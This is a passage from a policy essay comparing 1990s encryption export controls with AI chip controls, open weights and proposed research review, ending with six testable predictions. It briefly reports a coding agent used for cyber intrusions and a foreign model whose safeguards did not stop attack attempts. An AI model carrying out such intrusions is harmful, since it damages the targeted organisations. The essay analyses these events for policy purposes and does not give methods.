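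The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who can't get around the American safeguards, Kimi K3 may therefore compare better with the American models than it did in the tests.

Encryption reaches a point where more strength adds nothing useful. A foreign bank with a sound 128-bit cipher did not need a better American one. AI models have not reached such a point, so a foreign model six months behind puts its users at a disadvantage. Restrictions on the best model can therefore have some value even when the second best is free.

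Running Kimi K3 also takes far more expensive hardware than running PGP, which needed only a home computer. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model's weights takes about twenty of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. Users who don't buy the chips can rent them or pay a company that runs the model.

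### Chips and remote access

A government can find and restrict the large-scale equipment needed to train a frontier model much more easily than it can find a program on a disk. Zimmermann could write PGP alone, but few organizations can afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the hardware and energy cost of training one has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020, and that a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if this continues. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI.

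Controls on chips affect the people the government wants to slow down in AI, because developers need a lot of computing power, whereas in cryptography it was the codebreakers who needed it.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use the chips in data centers elsewhere. BIS (2026) said a new rule would stop them from avoiding the restrictions this way. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to provide advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or several other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 chip scores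 about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share their work count as one, and those already above the threshold have ninety days to obtain a license.

The same rule formally removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The government thus dropped its only standing rule on weights while tightening controls on hardware. It can still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as it did in June.

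Early reports suggest that the chip rule may slow Chinese companies. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), Moonshot's gap between releases could grow from six months to twelve or longer, and Z.AI's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These forecasts were made within ten days of the rule's start, when data centers still had more than two months to get their licenses. Z.AI's model could also be late for other reasons. Releases during 2027 will be better evidence of the rule's effect.

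One weakness of chip controls is that much research needs few chips. Scher cites a study of two leading models, which found that researchers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the algorithmic improvements behind them. The remote-access limit is almost a hundred times higher. Some of the most important methods show their full value only in large training runs, so the limit may delay their use, but it does little to stop people from discovering them.

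The other weakness of chip controls is that the computing needed to match a past frontier system falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same result would take about one twenty-third as much after three years. Chip controls can therefore delay a country's progress without permanently denying it a particular ability, much as the export rules delayed strong encryption.

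### Whether wide release helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) explains what determines whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway and whether an adequate defense exists. AI researchers had often borrowed their answer from computer security, where publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because the manufacturer can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this might not hold for AI research.

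A published cipher makes anyone who installs it safer, and the main losers are eavesdroppers, including the NSA. But people can use an AI model to defend a network or to attack one, and its developer cannot be sure which use will dominate.

AI agents have been used for both attack and defense. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese government used the company's coding agent against about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. In July of that year, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

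Discovering a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it in time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that organizations with little money and old computers face stronger attackers but have trouble using AI to protect themselves. This is a stronger argument for giving defenders a head start, which is the purpose of Executive Order 14409, than for permanent secrecy. It also means a head start will help a large bank more than a small hospital.

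The industry disagrees about open weights for similar reasons. On July 24, 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies signed a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. The leading developers of closed models did not sign it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were in Washington that week making the opposite case about Chinese open-weight models. Companies on both sides had a commercial interest in the policy they supported.

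### Who keeps the secrets

In the 1970s the NSA wanted to keep cryptography research secret, while the researchers wanted to publish it. Most AI researchers still shared their work openly in 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) noted that those who held back results usually did so to protect intellectual property. It also warned that companies might cite the danger of misuse when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors.

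Frontier companies now disclose much less. Scher and colleagues compared well-known models but could find confident estimates of training computation for only some, because the data were not public. Scher expects that if these companies keep their methods secret, outsiders will have to rely on what open-source developers know, which may be several months behind.

Cryptographers published their methods, and the government restricted the products. AI companies tend to keep their methods secret and sell access to the product. Their secrecy gives the government some of what Inman wanted without a law or a constitutional dispute. But companies protect what their competitors would value, which may be very different from what criminals would value. For example, a company can closely guard an efficient training method while selling access to a model that helps with hacking.

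Commercial secrets are also hard to keep. Scher notes that an important method may be a small piece of knowledge that is difficult to protect, and expects companies to have trouble keeping out well-funded foreign spies. A competitor can also publish its own method, as Moonshot did when it released a technical report and some of its training software along with Kimi K3. Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs or countries. Woodward and Rogoyski think the movement of experts can make controls largely ineffective over time, and cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

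### Foreign supply

Encryption products came from so many countries that no agreement between two governments could have closed the market. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier AI. If China stopped releasing model weights, much of the foreign supply of models would disappear.

Foreign supply of AI is also less independent of American supply than it looks. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities that Chinese companies create with their own talent, data and chips from those they derive from the United States, through means including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Foreign cipher makers also learned from American research, but they no longer needed American companies once a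 method was published. If Chinese developers depend on a steady supply of new American models to copy, slower American progress would slow them down too, which would weaken the objection that foreigners will supply whatever Americans withhold.

Allies may still build alternatives if they fear losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and afterward kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Keeping up with frontier AI costs more, because a satellite system can serve for years, while a model can fall behind within months.

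### Are controls futile, or is the analogy misleading?

The 1990s can be read as evidence that controls on computing knowledge are futile. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls failed. They say the usual lesson is that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and they see the same problem in open-weight models. Brundage and co-authors had predicted in 2018 that limiting the spread of AI code could not fully prevent misuse, because some people would not comply and capable spies could steal the code.

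This reading is convincing for papers, algorithms and published weights. It is less convincing as a general verdict, because the rules did delay mass-market products with strong encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski's own cost figures also show that copying a frontier model is much easier than training one.

On another reading, cryptography is the wrong comparison. Encryption was cheap to make and mainly defensive, and the harm the NSA feared came slowly because few people wanted encryption. Those facts offer no reassurance about AI, which is already in huge demand and can carry out attacks itself. AI's greater danger strengthens the case for trying to control it, but doesn't make its algorithms any harder to copy. Controls might work on the parts of AI that, unlike encryption, are expensive to make.

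Brundage and co-authors also anticipated part of the solution companies adopted. They asked whether a developer could allow wide use of a model with less misuse by offering it as a central service and withholding the technical details from customers. The leading American companies now sell their models this way. Brundage and co-authors doubted that the arrangement could last as more people gained the computing power and expertise to build their own models, and Kimi K3 suggests their doubt was justified.

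### Proposals for compulsory review of research

Some researchers now want much stronger controls than Inman did. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to prevent AI much smarter than people until developers can build it safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips together outside monitored sites. It would also make some AI research illegal, because better algorithms could defeat these limits. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

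Scher then examines how inspectors could verify a research ban. Organizations and researchers working close to the forbidden areas might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Software could screen the submissions, which would help with the number of papers that makes voluntary review impractical. Scher cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent, but that law worked mostly on government contractors and failed against Davida.

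A ban would also have to reach work that chip inspectors could not see. If about half of important improvements need fewer than eight H100s, researchers could develop them below the agreement's sixteen-chip limit. Scher considers such small clusters effectively undetectable and would rely partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them. Criminal penalties would also deter people. Scher guesses that they would cut effort on frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The Cornell symposium gives the guess modest support, since even an unclear threat kept two graduate students from presenting their papers.

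AI systems may eventually do most of this research themselves. Scher expects people to object less to monitoring software than to monitoring scientists. But copies of a program would be harder to track than a few thousand experts. This would be a new problem, because the government's attempts to control cryptography always concerned human researchers.

### Six conditional predictions

1. If the government asks AI researchers to submit papers voluntarily, most of them won't. Cryptographers submitted perhaps a third of their papers when the field was tiny, and the practice faded as it grew. A program that received at least half of the papers in a defined area of AI for three years, and answered them promptly, would refute this prediction.

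2. As long as the Commerce Department can restrict a model at short notice, the leading American developers will take part in the NSA-led review of models. Encryption companies that needed export licenses usually negotiated with the NSA before they applied, and Xerox withheld Merkle's paper. The prediction would be wrong if a leading developer openly refused the review for two models in a row and went on selling them.

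3. Suppose the government restricts foreign access to American models for more than a year while comparable foreign models are available. Customers will start to leave, and commercial pressure will lead the government to loosen the restriction within five years. Foreign competition helped bring down the encryption rules, though that took longer. A broad restriction that lasted more than five years without a noticeable loss of customers would count against this.

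4. If the government enforces the November 2026 chip rule and Chinese companies find no comparable source of computing power, they will release frontier models more slowly in 2027. The historical basis is loose: export controls delayed strong encryption where most users depended on a few American suppliers. Moonshot could disprove this by releasing a major model every six months and staying as close to the American frontier as it was in July 2026.

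5. If Chinese developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, American controls on weights will last longer and meet less opposition from business. In the 1990s companies persuaded Congress partly by pointing to foreign products. The prediction fails if developers elsewhere fill the gap within a year, or if American companies win looser rules without a foreign rival to point to.

6. If Congress makes researchers get approval before publishing AI papers, and no major AI disaster has happened first, someone will sue and the government will narrow the rule before an appeals court makes a final decision. It loosened the encryption rules while the cases of Karn, Bernstein and Junger were still open. A disaster could change this by making the public more willing to accept secrecy, as it was with nuclear weapons. A final appeals court ruling that upheld the original requirement would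 refute the prediction, and so would several years of general compliance without a lawsuit.
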